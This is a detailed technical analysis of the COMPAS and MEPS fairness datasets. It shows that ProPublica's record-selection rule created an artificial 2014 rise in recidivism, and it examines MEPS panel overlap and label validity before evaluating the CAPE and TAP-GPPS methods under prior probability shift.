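Biswas and Mukherjee open their paper with COMPAS as an example of prior probability shift. They report that the share of white defendants with a new arrest rose from 32.7% for those screened in 2013 to 63.6% for those screened in 2014, while the share of Black defendants rose from 48.6% to 70.6%. If these figures were right, COMPAS would contain a large natural shift, and researchers would not have to create one by resampling.

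The rise is not real. It comes from an error that ProPublica made when it chose which records to keep.

### The error in ProPublica's file

Because ProPublica's criminal records end on April 1, 2016, it could follow people for two full years only if the county had screened them by April 1, 2014. In its article, ProPublica wrote that it had removed everyone with less than two years of information, which left 7,214 people. The rule it actually applied was different. Elements of Data Science's *Predicting Crime*, a chapter of an online course, quotes it from ProPublica's own notebook. A person stayed in the file if they met either of two conditions:

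- They had a new arrest within two years.
- They had spent at least two years outside jail and prison.

Together, the two conditions select people by outcome, although each seems reasonable because it ensures that the two-year outcome is known. Suppose the county screened someone on July 1, 2014, so that ProPublica could follow them for 21 months. ProPublica kept the record if police arrested this person again in the fifth month, because it met the first condition, but dropped it if police made no new arrest, because it then met neither. Everyone screened after the cutoff who remains in the data therefore has a positive label.

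Matias Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, reported the error in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. He sorted the records by screening date and found 998 people screened after April 1, 2014, all of whom had a new arrest. The effect is clearest in his rates by quarter.

| Screened in | New arrest within two years |
|---|---|
| January to March 2013 | 38.4% |
| April to June 2013 | 35.4% |
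| July to September 2013 | 35.5% |
| October to December 2013 | 35.3% |
| January to March 2014 | 35.2% |
| April to June 2014 | 99.1% |
| July to September 2014 | 100% |
| October to December 2014 | 100% |

The rate is steady for a year and then jumps to nearly 100% at the cutoff, which no change in crime or policing could explain. The rate for the second quarter of 2014 is just under 100% because ProPublica also kept people screened on April 1 who had no new arrest.

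Barenstein corrected the file by removing the 998 people, which reduced the file from 7,214 records to 6,216 and the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. ProPublica had kept 44% more people with a new arrest than it should have. Barenstein could not tell whether ProPublica had intended the rule or made a coding error.

He also checked the correction with a survival analysis, which counts each person for as long as the records cover them and so needs no two-year cutoff. He used the 10,331 people in the file before ProPublica applied its rule, including those screened later in 2014 who had no new arrest, and estimated that 34.2% had a new arrest within two years. If rearrests had surged in 2014, this estimate should be well above the corrected rate, but it is slightly below it.

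### The 2014 rates without the error

Barenstein published a year before Biswas and Mukherjee and did not give corrected rates by year and race. Nobody seems to have published a recalculation of the 2014 figures, but the counts in the two papers are enough for an approximate one.

Biswas and Mukherjee had 1,809 test records, 60.86% of them for Black defendants, which makes 1,101 Black and 708 white defendants. The published rates imply that 777 of the Black defendants and 450 of the white defendants were positives. Barenstein's tables list 1,901 Black defendants with a new arrest before his correction and 1,344 after it, a surplus of 557. For white defendants, the counts were 966 and 644, a surplus of 322. All of these surplus defendants were screened after April 1, 2014, so they belong in the test set.

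| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Test records from 2014 | 1,101 | 708 |
| Of these, positive | 777 | 450 |
| Surplus positives | 557 | 322 |
| Records left | 544 | 386 |
| Of these, positive | 220 | 128 |
| Prevalence in 2014, as published | 70.6% | 63.6% |
| Prevalence in 2014, without the surplus | 40% | 33% |
| Prevalence in 2013, as published | 48.6% | 32.7% |

Without the surplus, prevalence is the same in both years for white defendants and lower in 2014 for Black defendants. The surplus makes up nearly half of the test set and more than 70% of its positives.

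The calculation is approximate because the two papers cleaned the data slightly differently. Biswas and Mukherjee used 6,087 records of Black and white defendants over the two years, and ProPublica's file has 6,150. The 63 missing records might include some of the surplus people, in which case the table subtracts too many. Even if all 63 were surplus, the 2014 rates would be about 45% for Black defendants and 37% for white defendants, which is still a fall in one group and a rise of only 4 percentage points in the other.

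Much of the apparent fall among Black defendants probably comes from the choice of label. Biswas and Mukherjee used the column "is_recid", which marks any later arrest up to April 2016. People screened in 2013 therefore had 27 to 39 months in which to be arrested again, while those screened in early 2014 had 24 to 27. Barenstein found 220 people marked in this column whose new arrest came after more than two years, although *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* describes the column as limited to two years. Comparing the totals in the two papers suggests that at least 117 of these people were Black and 48 were white. If all of them were screened in 2013, the two-year rates for that year were about 44% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. By early 2014, the rate would then have fallen 4 points for Black defendants and risen 3 points for white defendants, and both changes are small enough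 to be due to chance.

After the correction, only the first quarter of 2014 remains, and its reoffending rate is slightly inflated. ProPublica required people without a new arrest to have spent two years out of custody, but didn't require this of people with a new arrest. According to Barenstein, about 88% of those without a new arrest who were screened in mid-January 2014 met the requirement, compared with only 71% of those screened around April 1. Barenstein therefore considers early January 2014 the best cutoff. That choice hardly changes the overall rate, which is 36.3% with a cutoff of January 15, but it would leave almost no 2014 data to compare with 2013.

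### Why the error looks like a prior shift

The error added positives to the 2014 data and left out negatives. Stratified resampling deliberately makes the same change, but it draws people at random. ProPublica's extra positives were instead people whose new arrest came soon enough to appear in the records, at most 24 months after screening for someone screened in April 2014 and 15 months for someone screened in December. People arrested again quickly might have higher risk scores than others with a new arrest.

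People with a new arrest had almost the same scores whether they were screened before or after the cutoff. Of those screened up to the cutoff, 63% had a medium or high score, compared with 62% of those screened after it. In Barenstein's counts, the share for Black defendants was 72% in both periods. For white defendants it was 51% before and 54% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

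If the error works like a prior shift, the formulas for a fixed classifier should predict how the correction changes the metrics for Northpointe's score. This can be tested by putting the true and false positive rates from the uncorrected file into the formulas with the corrected prevalence, then comparing the results with the corrected data.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
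| Prevalence, uncorrected | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Prevalence, corrected | 42.8% | 30.2% |
| False positive rate, both files | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| True positive rate, uncorrected | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| True positive rate, corrected | 72.1% | 51.2% |
| Positive predictive value, uncorrected | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Positive predictive value, predicted | 54.6% | 49.1% |
| Positive predictive value, corrected | 54.6% | 48.6% |
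| Acceptance rate, uncorrected | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Acceptance rate, predicted | 56.5% | 32.2% |
| Acceptance rate, corrected | 56.5% | 31.8% |

The predictions are exact to the first decimal for Black defendants and within half a point for white defendants. The correction removes no negatives, so it cannot change the false positive rate. The evidence that the error behaves like a prior shift is therefore the true positive rate, which stayed stable even though the correction could have changed it.

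This evidence concerns only the score, so the surplus people could still differ from other positives in features that the score doesn't reflect. Recorded age differs between the years because, as Barenstein points out, ProPublica calculated everyone's age as of April 2016 instead of at screening. The recorded ages are therefore one to three years too high, and the error is on average about a year larger for people screened in 2013 than for people screened in 2014. Training a classifier on one year and testing it on the other therefore introduces a small shift in age that has nothing to do with the defendants.

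### Which findings depend on the error

ProPublica's main finding, the gap in error rates, still holds. The violation of equalized odds is 42 percentage points instead of 41. The score ranks people by risk as accurately as before.

Removing the surplus somewhat weakens Northpointe's defense, which relied on similar predictive value and accuracy in the two groups. The gap in predictive value grows from 3.8 to 6.0 percentage points, and the gap in accuracy from 3.2 to 6.5. Northpointe had used ProPublica's file for its reply without noticing the error, as had Flores and his colleagues. The correction also changes what a score means, because people with a new arrest outnumber the rest only from a score of about 7, rather than a little over 5.

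The yearly split is therefore not useful as evidence about natural shifts. Biswas and Mukherjee took their method's good results as a sign that it is robust to more than prior shifts, since the changes between years might include other kinds. This argument fails for COMPAS because the shift was almost entirely an artificial prior shift, the kind their method was designed for.

The split can still serve as a test under a constructed shift, because the labels are correct. Police did arrest the 998 people again, and a method that adapts to the higher prevalence is responding correctly to the data it receives. Differences in error rates measured on the split should also be close to those in the corrected data. The surplus does distort proportional equality and prevalence difference, because both compare a classifier's acceptance rates with the true prevalence in the target. The ratio of white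 to Black prevalence in the 2014 data is 0.90 with the surplus and about 0.82 without it. A classifier that scores perfectly on the published test set would flag far too many of the people Broward County screened in 2014.

The test set also draws its positives from the whole of 2014 but nearly all its negatives from the first three months. If the county's defendants or its screening practice changed during the year, a classifier could appear better or worse at separating the two than it is.

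Asiaee and Aryan write that they follow Biswas and Mukherjee in using COMPAS to simulate a drift in prevalence over time. If they used the same years and the same file, their data contain the same error. None of their published findings depends on it, because they report numerical results only for synthetic data and Adult, and their proof of the theorem on equalized odds uses no dataset.

### The uncorrected file is still in use

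The dataset's online documentation, *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, lists only wrong names and dates of birth as known errors. Researchers who rely on it would not learn that almost a third of the file's two-year positives should not be there.

*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026), a recent example, applies ProPublica's filters, keeps 5,278 Black and white defendants, and reports that 47.1% of the people in its test data were rearrested. In Barenstein's corrected file, the figure for these two groups is about 38%. The paper does not study shifts between years, so the error mainly affects the overall rearrest rate it reports and any measure that depends on that rate.

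Removing everyone screened after April 1, 2014 takes one line of code and is enough for research that treats COMPAS as a single sample, but not for comparing 2013 with 2014. To compare the years, researchers would have to return to the larger file of people assessed before trial and shorten the follow-up to one year. Even someone screened on the last day of 2014 has 15 months of records, so everyone screened in either year could be labeled by whether they were arrested again within a year. Researchers would still need to account for time in custody.

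Another option is to model the time until a new arrest instead of a yes-or-no outcome. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) does this for around 10,000 of the same defendants, using the periods they spent out of custody, to find when racial differences in rearrest appear. This approach keeps people with short follow-up in the analysis, but most fairness methods, including those tested on the yearly split, need a yes-or-no label.

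## What does the MEPS label measure, and are its yearly samples independent?

In Biswas and Mukherjee's second yearly split, about half of the people in the 2016 MEPS test data also seem to be in the 2015 training data. The shift between the years is also small enough that it could be due to chance. The split contains no known error like ProPublica's, but its label counts the care people received, which can differ from the care they needed.

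### How the survey works

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) starts surveying a new group of households, called a panel, every year. It picks these households from those that answered the previous year's National Health Interview Survey, a larger federal survey (Chowdhury, Machlin and Gwet, *Methodology Report #33*, 2019). Interviewers question each panel in five rounds over 30 months to collect data for two calendar years. Two panels therefore run at the same time, and AHRQ combines their data to produce each year's figures.

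| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 18 | Second year | | |
| Panel 19 | First year | Second year | |
| Panel 20 | | First year | Second year |
| Panel 21 | | | First year |

The survey represents civilians who live outside institutions, so it leaves out people in nursing homes, prisons and the military. It oversamples minority groups to make estimates for them more precise. For Panel 20, AHRQ took every available household with an Asian, Hispanic or Black member, but only 84% of the other households that had completed the earlier survey and 53% of those that had completed part of it. The earlier survey had already oversampled the same minorities.

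AHRQ corrects for this with survey weights, as the Census Bureau does in Adult's source. The weights' adjustment for people who didn't respond has become more important because the overall response rate fell from 70.2% in 1996 to 46.0% in 2016. The 2016 rate is the product of two response rates, 73% for households in the earlier survey and 63% for those then selected for MEPS. AHRQ introduced a new sample design in 2017 and planned to use it until 2025.

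### What the label counts

The usual fairness task is to predict how much care people use, not how much it costs. IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit, or AIF360, includes a tutorial that defines the label. It adds up five counts for the year:

- visits to a doctor's office or similar practice
- outpatient visits to a hospital
- emergency room visits
- nights spent in a hospital
- home health visits

The label is positive if the total is at least ten. The total includes nights in hospital, although Biswas and Mukherjee describe it as a number of trips. One hospital stay of ten nights therefore produces the same label as ten doctor visits, but the two patients may have very different needs.

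According to the tutorial, the average total is roughly ten, but only about 17% of people reach it. A small number of people with very high totals must pull the average up, so the median is far below ten. Asiaee and Aryan count everyone above the median as positive, so close to 50% of people are positive, including many with only moderate use of care. A classifier for their task has to separate moderate users from light users instead of finding heavy users, as the toolkit's task requires.

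Using the median as the cutoff also limits which shifts are possible. If researchers recalculate the median each year, about half of the people are positive every year, even if everyone sees a doctor more often, so prevalence can rise in one group only if it falls in another. Keeping the first year's median would avoid this. Asiaee and Aryan do not specify which median they used, and they report no results for MEPS.

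### Use of care as a proxy for need

The tutorial describes a hypothetical company that scores people for care management, a service that gives extra support to patients who need it. A positive prediction is therefore a benefit, unlike in COMPAS. The label is a proxy for need, and it fails when people need care but don't get it. For example, someone who needs 12 visits a year but can afford only seven has a negative label. A classifier that predicts this label correctly would give that person a low priority for help.

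Cost is also a flawed measure of health need. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan analyzed an algorithm that guided health decisions for over 70 million people in the US. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Ramamurthy, 2019) reports that Black patients with the highest risk scores had significantly more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Hospitals and insurers had used spending as a proxy for need, but an algorithm can predict spending accurately and still underestimate how ill some patients are.

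Singh and Ramamurthy looked for the same pattern in MEPS. They compared non-Hispanic white and non-Hispanic Black people in Panel 20, using spending in 2016 and health in 2015.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending | $5,900 | $4,000 |
| Share in the top tenth of spenders | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Within the top tenth: | | |
| Average number of priority conditions, such as diabetes | 3.5 | 3.8 |
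| Average self-rated physical health (1 is excellent, 5 is poor) | 2.84 | 3.01 |
| Average nights in hospital | 2.6 | 4.9 |

Black people were less likely to be among the top spenders, and those who were had worse health on average. Singh and Ramamurthy then trained a logistic regression on Panel 19 to predict who would be in the top tenth. When they applied it to Panel 20, it selected 10.7% of white people and 6.8% of Black people. The Black people it selected had an average of 5.2 priority conditions, compared with 4.9 for the white people.

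This supports the argument against cost as a proxy, but the evidence from MEPS is weaker than Singh and Ramamurthy suggest. They write that Black people were sicker on almost all measures, but in the sample as a whole, Black people had fewer priority conditions than white people (1.8 compared with 2.0), although they rated their health slightly worse. In Panel 19, the health differences among top spenders were mostly smaller, and white people in that group had more emergency visits. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures and does not adjust them for age. The number of conditions may also understate illness among people who rarely see a doctor, because a condition appears in the data only after a diagnosis.

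Singh and Ramamurthy describe emergency visits and hospital nights as somewhat better proxies for health than spending. The toolkit's label includes both, but in Panel 20 they averaged only about 0.5 per white person and 0.7 per Black person, out of an average total of roughly ten. Most of the total comes from office visits, outpatient visits and home care, which depend more on whether people can pay and find a provider.

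The toolkit also gives classifiers each person's insurance coverage and income category as features. If uninsured people make fewer visits, a classifier can learn to rank them lower regardless of their health.

Changes in insurance could shift the label even if nobody's health changes. Chowdhury and colleagues report that the insured share of people under 65 rose from 87.2% in 2013 to 92.4% in 2016. If newly insured people see doctors more often, prevalence rises, and the new positives are mainly people who used to lack insurance. The features of positives then also change, so this would not be a pure prior shift.

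### Errors in the counts

AHRQ's *MEPS HC-184* (2018), the guide to a file of 2016 data, explains that one person answers for the whole household. That person has to remember everyone's visits since the last interview, nearly five months earlier on average. AHRQ also contacts some of the doctors and hospitals, but mainly to correct or complete the spending data, so the visit counts depend largely on one person's memory.

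Forgotten visits matter most near the cutoff. If a household reports only 80% of its visits, someone who made 12 has a recorded total of nine or ten, so the label can be negative or positive. Someone who made 30 is still labeled positive. If households in one group forget more visits than households in another, the recorded prevalences differ even when actual use is the same. A classifier can then appear to have too many false positives in the group that reports less, for the same reason that unsolved crimes distort error rates in COMPAS.

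Some people's counts cover less than a year. The data include people who were born or died during the year, or who spent part of it in a nursing home, in prison, in the military or abroad. AHRQ records their care only for the months they belonged to the survey's target population. The toolkit applies the same cutoff of ten to everyone, without adjusting for the number of months. Someone who had eight visits by March and then died therefore gets a negative label, despite probably being among the sickest people in the sample.

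### Racial groups and survey weights

The toolkit classifies people as "White" if they are white and not Hispanic, and everyone else, including white Hispanic people, as "Non-White". The second group combines populations that may differ greatly in health, insurance and use of care. Hispanic people probably form its largest part, since Panel 20 began with 2,706 households that AHRQ classified as Hispanic, compared with 1,881 Black and 954 Asian households. A classifier can have equal error rates for the two groups but very different error rates for Black and Asian people. Results for the toolkit's two groups can't be compared directly with Singh and Ramamurthy's, which leave out Hispanic and Asian people.

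Because of the oversampling, 63% of Biswas and Mukherjee's 2015 records belong to the non-white group, although about 60% of the US population was non-Hispanic white at the time. This affects any figure that combines the groups. In the 2015 data, 25.3% of white people and 12.4% of others are labeled as high use, or 17% overall. If the groups were in their actual proportions, the overall rate would be about 20%. A program that always predicts low use would therefore be correct for 83% of the records but only about 80% of the population.

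This problem affects gaps between the two groups less, because researchers calculate prevalence and error rates within each group. The weights can still change these rates by changing the mix of people within a group, such as the ratio of Hispanic to Asian people.

AIF360 keeps the survey weight in its MEPS data. The tutorial uses it in training to make people with larger weights count for more, rather than as a feature, which is how many researchers use Adult's weight. The tutorial also uses the weights to calculate prevalence. In Panel 20, weighted prevalence for non-white people in 2015 was 55% of that for white people. In the half of Panel 19 used for training, it was 48%. Biswas and Mukherjee define prevalence so that every record counts once. Their figures for 2015, which seem to cover both panels, give a ratio of 49%. For this comparison, the difference between panels is at least as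 large as the effect of ignoring the weights.

An unweighted analysis also counts people with a weight of zero as much as anyone else, though they have no effect on a weighted one. The toolkit's Panel 19 data probably include at least 100 such people. The toolkit has 15,830 records for that panel, but Chowdhury and colleagues count only 15,730 people in it in 2015. The likely reason is that AHRQ's files include some people who have no individual weight and are there only for calculations about families.

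### The same people in both years

Biswas and Mukherjee use 33,400 training records and 32,006 test records, and don't mention panels. The training data almost certainly combine both panels that were running in 2015, because the toolkit has 15,830 records for Panel 19 and 17,570 for Panel 20, which add up to exactly 33,400.

For 2016, the toolkit has 15,675 records from Panel 21. AHRQ's 2016 data come only from Panels 20 and 21, so the other 16,331 test records must be from Panel 20, this time in its second year.

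| | 2015 training data | 2016 test data |
|---|---|---|
| Panel 19 | 15,830 | |
| Panel 20 | 17,570 | 16,331 |
| Panel 21 | | 15,675 |
| Total | 33,400 | 32,006 |

AHRQ's own counts support this. Panel 20 shrank from 18,163 people in 2015 to 16,823 in 2016, a fall of 7.4%, compared with 7.1% in the table.

About 51% of the test records thus come from a panel that is also in the training data. A few of these people were not in the survey in 2015, such as newborns and people who later moved into a household. Others may have had too much missing information in one of the years. Still, most of the 16,331 people must appear in both datasets, because AHRQ follows the same households for two years.

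A person's 2015 and 2016 records differ in age and visit counts, but sex, race and most diagnoses stay the same. Past use of care is also a good predictor of future use, and Singh and Ramamurthy describe the previous year's spending as a strong predictor of future spending. A classifier that has partly memorized the 2015 records could match a person's 2016 record to the earlier one and repeat the old label, which would often be correct. Its accuracy would then be higher on these people than on people it has never seen.

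The size of this effect is unclear. Biswas and Mukherjee chose their classifiers' settings by cross-validation, which tests each version on records left out of its training and so discourages memorization. The effect on fairness is also hard to predict. If heavy use persists from year to year more often in one group, repeating old labels would raise the true positive rate more in that group.

The overlap also makes the two years look more alike than two separate samples would. Much of the comparison is between the same people a year apart, so the features of positives and negatives can change less. This weakens the main advantage of a yearly split over resampling.

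Researchers can easily avoid the overlap by keeping the panels apart, as the toolkit's tutorial does, for example, when it trains on Panel 19 and tests on Panel 21. They can also skip a year between samples. The 2014 data come from Panels 18 and 19 and the 2016 data from Panels 20 and 21, so they share no panel.

Even within one panel, the records are not independent. In 2015, the survey covered 33,893 people in 12,886 homes, or 2.6 per home. Members of a family share an income and often an insurance plan, and one of them reports everyone's visits. The tutorial splits Panel 19 at random and uses half of the records for training. If a person in the test set lives with two others, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them is in the training set. Splitting by household would prevent this, but the toolkit drops the household number, so researchers would have to go back to AHRQ's files.

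### How large is the shift?

Biswas and Mukherjee report the following prevalences:

| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| Non-white | 12.4% | 11.7% |

They report a small shift, only in the non-white group, and included MEPS partly to test their method under such conditions. The fall of 0.7 percentage points amounts to about 140 of the roughly 19,750 non-white people in the 2016 data.

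If all records were independent, the standard error of this difference (its typical error from chance) would be about 0.32 points. The fall would then be 2.2 standard errors, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. Two features of the survey change this calculation.

First, people in the same household or neighborhood tend to be similar, so each additional person adds less information. The design effect measures this loss as the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have in a simple random sample of the same size. Chowdhury and colleagues report design effects for average spending of 2.8 in 2015 and 2.2 in 2016. With a design effect of 2.5, the standard error rises to 0.51 points and the fall is only 1.4 standard errors. This may overstate the standard error, because part of the published design effect comes from unequal weights, which Biswas and Mukherjee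 did not use.

The overlap has the opposite effect, because some of the chance variation cancels out when the same people are in both samples. If half of the people are the same and the correlation between their labels in the two years is 0.5, the standard error falls by about 13%. With both corrections, the decline is about 1.6 standard errors, which is consistent with either a small real decline or no change.

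Even if the decline is real, it has little effect on fairness. For a classifier with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20%, the decline would lower the non-white group's acceptance rate by 0.35 points and its positive predictive value from 33% to 32%. Biswas and Mukherjee's estimate of prevalence in the 2016 data was off by 2 points for white people and 0.6 points for non-white people, so their method could hardly detect a shift of this size.

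The non-white share also changed, falling from 62.9% to 61.7%. This probably reflects AHRQ's sampling more than any change in the population. Between the two years, Panel 21 replaced Panel 19. Households with an Asian, Hispanic or Black member fell from 58% of those selected for Panel 19 to 54% of those selected for Panel 21, because AHRQ took a larger share of the other households.

Differences between panels can also look like changes over time. The tutorial trains a classifier on Panel 19, using adjusted weights to make it fairer, and applies it to all three panels. The table gives the rate for non-white people divided by the rate for white people. The Panel 19 figures come from parts of that panel.

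| | Year | Ratio of prevalences | Ratio of acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 19 | 2015 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Panel 20 | 2015 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Panel 21 | 2016 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

Chance differences between the samples could explain the fall in the acceptance ratio from 0.81 to 0.74. The tutorial treats this fall as drift between 2015 and 2016, and retrains the classifier. But Panel 19 also covers 2015, and its ratios are almost the same as those for 2016. The two panels from 2015 differ about as much as Panel 20 differs from Panel 21. With a design effect of about 2.4, the gap between their prevalence ratios is roughly 1.4 standard errors.

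## What have experiments on these datasets shown about fairness methods under prior shift?

Two methods adapt a classifier to new prevalences without labels from the target data. CAPE, by Biswas and Mukherjee, is designed to accept a share of each group equal to the share that is actually positive. TAP-GPPS, by Asiaee and Aryan, is designed to accept the same share of every group. In published tests, both methods largely meet these goals, but the evidence that they predict well is weaker. On COMPAS, CAPE is no more accurate than a rule that flags everyone.

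### How CAPE works

CAPE stands for Combinatorial Algorithm for Proportional Equality. It treats each group separately, in three steps:

1. It resamples the group's training records to ten prevalences, from 5% to 95%, and trains a classifier on each sample.
2. It estimates the group's prevalence in the target from the target's features.
3. It applies all ten classifiers to the target and keeps the one whose acceptance rate is closest to that estimate.

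Biswas and Mukherjee explain the second step with the adjusted count, which estimates prevalence as (acceptance rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). They estimate the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) by cross-validation on the source. If a classifier has a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 15%, and accepts 30% of the target, the estimate is 15 / 25, or 60%. Dividing by a small number magnifies errors, so an error of 1 point in this acceptance rate moves the estimate by 4 points. In their experiments, they used a variant called the scaled probability average, which replaces yes-or-no predictions with probabilities and is more stable on small samples.

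They also proved an upper bound on the prevalence difference, the distance between a group's prevalence and its acceptance rate. The bound is the sum of three terms: the error in the estimated prevalence, half the spacing between the training prevalences (5 points), and the largest difference between a classifier's training prevalence and its acceptance rate on the target.

The first test used synthetic data, with a prevalence of 50% in training and 81 combinations of prevalences in the target. When prevalence fell to 10% in both groups, CAPE correctly classified 94% of one group and 93% of the other. A plain classifier, trained only for accuracy, correctly classified 88% and 86%, which is worse than the 90% achieved by always predicting "no". CAPE's advantage disappeared when prevalence did not change.

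Biswas and Mukherjee wrongly state that the plain classifier in this test accepted 50% of the second group whatever its prevalence. The acceptance formula shows that the rate changes with prevalence for any classifier better than chance, and their table implies a rate of 21% at a prevalence of 10%.

### CAPE on COMPAS

For COMPAS, Biswas and Mukherjee trained on defendants screened in 2013 and tested on those screened in 2014. The prevalence of recidivism rises sharply between the two years because of ProPublica's selection error. CAPE estimated the 2014 prevalence as 59% for white defendants and 64% for Black defendants, while the recorded figures were 64% and 71%.

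The table compares CAPE with the plain classifier and two of the rival methods from IBM's toolkit. Reweighing gives training records weights that remove the link between group and label. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict a person's group from the classifier's predictions, and penalizes the classifier when the second model succeeds. The last two rows, calculated from the published prevalences, show trivial rules. One flags everyone, and the other flags people at random at the rates CAPE estimated. The equalized odds gap is the sum of the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates.

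| | Accuracy, white | Accuracy, Black | Equalized odds gap (points) | Proportional equality (0 is best) | Larger prevalence difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE | 64.0% | 69.4% | 11 | 0.08 | 8 |
| Plain classifier | 55.2% | 68.4% | 42 | 0.38 | 35 |
| Reweighing | 58.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 0.27 | 34 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 54.9% | 62.1% | 21 | 0.25 | 36 |
| Flag everyone | 63.6% | 70.6% | 0 | 0.10 | 36 |
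| Flag at random | 52.5% | 55.9% | 10 | 0.02 | 6 |

CAPE clearly improves on the plain classifier, which flagged only 28% of white defendants in a year when 64% had a positive label. But flagging everyone classifies ten more of the 1,809 defendants correctly than CAPE does. That difference is too small to show which rule is more accurate, given typical sampling errors of 1.8 points for white defendants and 1.4 points for Black defendants.

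Random flagging does about as well as CAPE on the three fairness columns, so CAPE's results there mostly show that it estimated the prevalences fairly well. CAPE is still more useful than random flagging or flagging everyone. It is far more accurate than random flagging, and it clears 54% of the white defendants and 62% of the Black defendants who were not rearrested, whereas flagging everyone clears nobody.

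Biswas and Mukherjee discuss the rule that flags everyone only to show that it has a large prevalence difference. They report the gap in its accuracy between groups, but not the accuracies themselves. A version of calibrated equalized odds, a rival to CAPE that adjusts predictions after training, behaved partly like this rule, flagging every Black defendant and 20% of white defendants. Its accuracy for Black defendants, 70.6%, was higher than CAPE's.

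CAPE's gain over the plain classifier seems to come from flagging more people, not from telling them apart better. The true positive rate minus the false positive rate is 24 points for white defendants with either method. For Black defendants, it is 35 points with CAPE and 40 with the plain classifier. Biswas and Mukherjee did not include a natural comparison, the plain classifier with its cutoffs lowered until it flags the estimated share of each group. The comparison with the other methods is also uneven, because CAPE uses the features of the whole 2014 sample while they learn only from 2013 data.

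### CAPE on MEPS

In MEPS, a positive label means heavy use of health care. The share of positive labels barely changed between the 2015 training data and the 2016 test data. About half of the test records probably belong to people who were also in the training data, which may raise every method's accuracy.

| | Accuracy, white | Accuracy, non-white | Equalized odds gap (points) | Proportional equality | Larger prevalence difference (points) |
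|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE | 79.4% | 88.3% | 13 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Plain classifier | 76.6% | 89.0% | 3 | 0.48 | 22 |
| Reweighing | 73.1% | 76.0% | 6 | 0.86 | 19 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 79.1% | 88.9% | 9 | 0.73 | 12 |
| Mark nobody | 74.7% | 88.3% | 0 | undefined | 25 |

For non-white people, CAPE is exactly as accurate as marking nobody. For white people it is about 5 points better. It also finds 58% of the heavy users among white people and 51% among others, whereas the plain classifier finds only about a tenth in each group. That is why the plain classifier's equalized odds gap is so small: it misses nearly everyone in both groups. (Its published error rates fit its accuracies only if the columns for the two groups are swapped, which doesn't affect the gap.)

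The plain classifier marks 3.7% of white people and 1.4% of others as heavy users, but the actual rates are 25.3% and 11.7%. There was hardly any shift, so these low rates can't be a failure to adapt to it. A classifier that maximizes accuracy marks people as heavy users only if their probability of heavy use is above one half, and few people reach that. CAPE does better on the last two columns because it marks more people as heavy users.

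An even simpler method, which assumes no shift, would do equally well on those columns. If the cutoffs were set so that the classifier accepted each group at its 2015 prevalence, 25.3% and 12.4%, the prevalence differences would be 0 and 0.7 points. Proportional equality would be 0.12, slightly better than CAPE's 0.14. MEPS therefore gives no evidence that CAPE's adaptation to the target helps.

Biswas and Mukherjee also tried CAPE on one person at a time, without using the rest of the target data. They expected this version to do worse, and on COMPAS it did. On MEPS its proportional equality was better, 0.05 instead of 0.14, although its prevalence differences were larger in both groups. It accepted too many people in each group by nearly the same proportion, which has little effect on proportional equality because that measure is a ratio.

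### How TAP-GPPS works

TAP-GPPS is short for target-aware post-processing under group-conditional prior probability shift. It keeps one trained model and changes how developers use its probabilities:

1. Train a model on the source and calibrate its probabilities.
2. Estimate each group's prevalence in the target from unlabeled records.
3. Correct each person's probability for the change in their group's prevalence.
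4. Choose a separate cutoff for each group, so that the same share of every group is accepted.

Asiaee and Aryan use two methods for the second step. Expectation maximization takes the source prevalence as its first estimate, corrects each person's predicted probability for the current estimate, and averages the corrected probabilities to get the next estimate. It repeats this until the estimate settles, for at most 50 rounds. Black box shift estimation measures how often the model makes each prediction for each true label on the source data. It then inverts the table of these rates, the confusion matrix, to estimate the target prevalence from the model's predictions on the target data. With two labels, this is the same calculation as the adjusted count.

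The correction in the third step follows from Bayes' rule. It is simplest in terms of odds, where π is the group's prevalence:

target odds = source odds × [π_target / (1 − π_target)] / [π_source / (1 − π_source)].

In Adult, 10.9% of women have high incomes. If that share rises to 15%, every woman's odds of having a high income are multiplied by 1.44, so a probability of 40% becomes 49%. A rise from 30.4% to 40% among men multiplies their odds by 1.53, so a probability of 40% becomes just over 50%.

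In the last step, the algorithm tries a range of acceptance rates. For each rate, it finds the cutoff in each group that gives this rate on the unlabeled target data. It then estimates the error from the estimated prevalences and from the true and false positive rates measured on the source, and picks the acceptance rate with the lowest estimated error.

Under demographic parity, the correction affects only the choice of acceptance rate. It raises or lowers all the probabilities in a group together, so their order stays the same. If the algorithm accepts the top 30% of women, it accepts the same women with or without the correction. An error in the estimated prevalence can likewise change the chosen acceptance rate, but it doesn't disturb parity.

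### TAP-GPPS on synthetic data

The synthetic test supports this. In the source data, prevalence was 30% in one group and 50% in the other, and the target data swapped the two figures. Asiaee and Aryan averaged the results over ten runs. All gaps are in percentage points.

| | Accuracy | Acceptance rate gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.7% | 10.6 | 2.9 | 14.4 |
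| Group cutoffs without the correction | 81.0% | 2.3 | 14.9 | 23.5 |
| TAP-GPPS, expectation maximization | 81.0% | 2.0 | 15.2 | 22.9 |
| TAP-GPPS, black box estimation | 81.1% | 2.0 | 15.4 | 22.8 |
| Cutoffs tuned with target labels | 81.8% | 3.7 | 10.4 | 19.6 |

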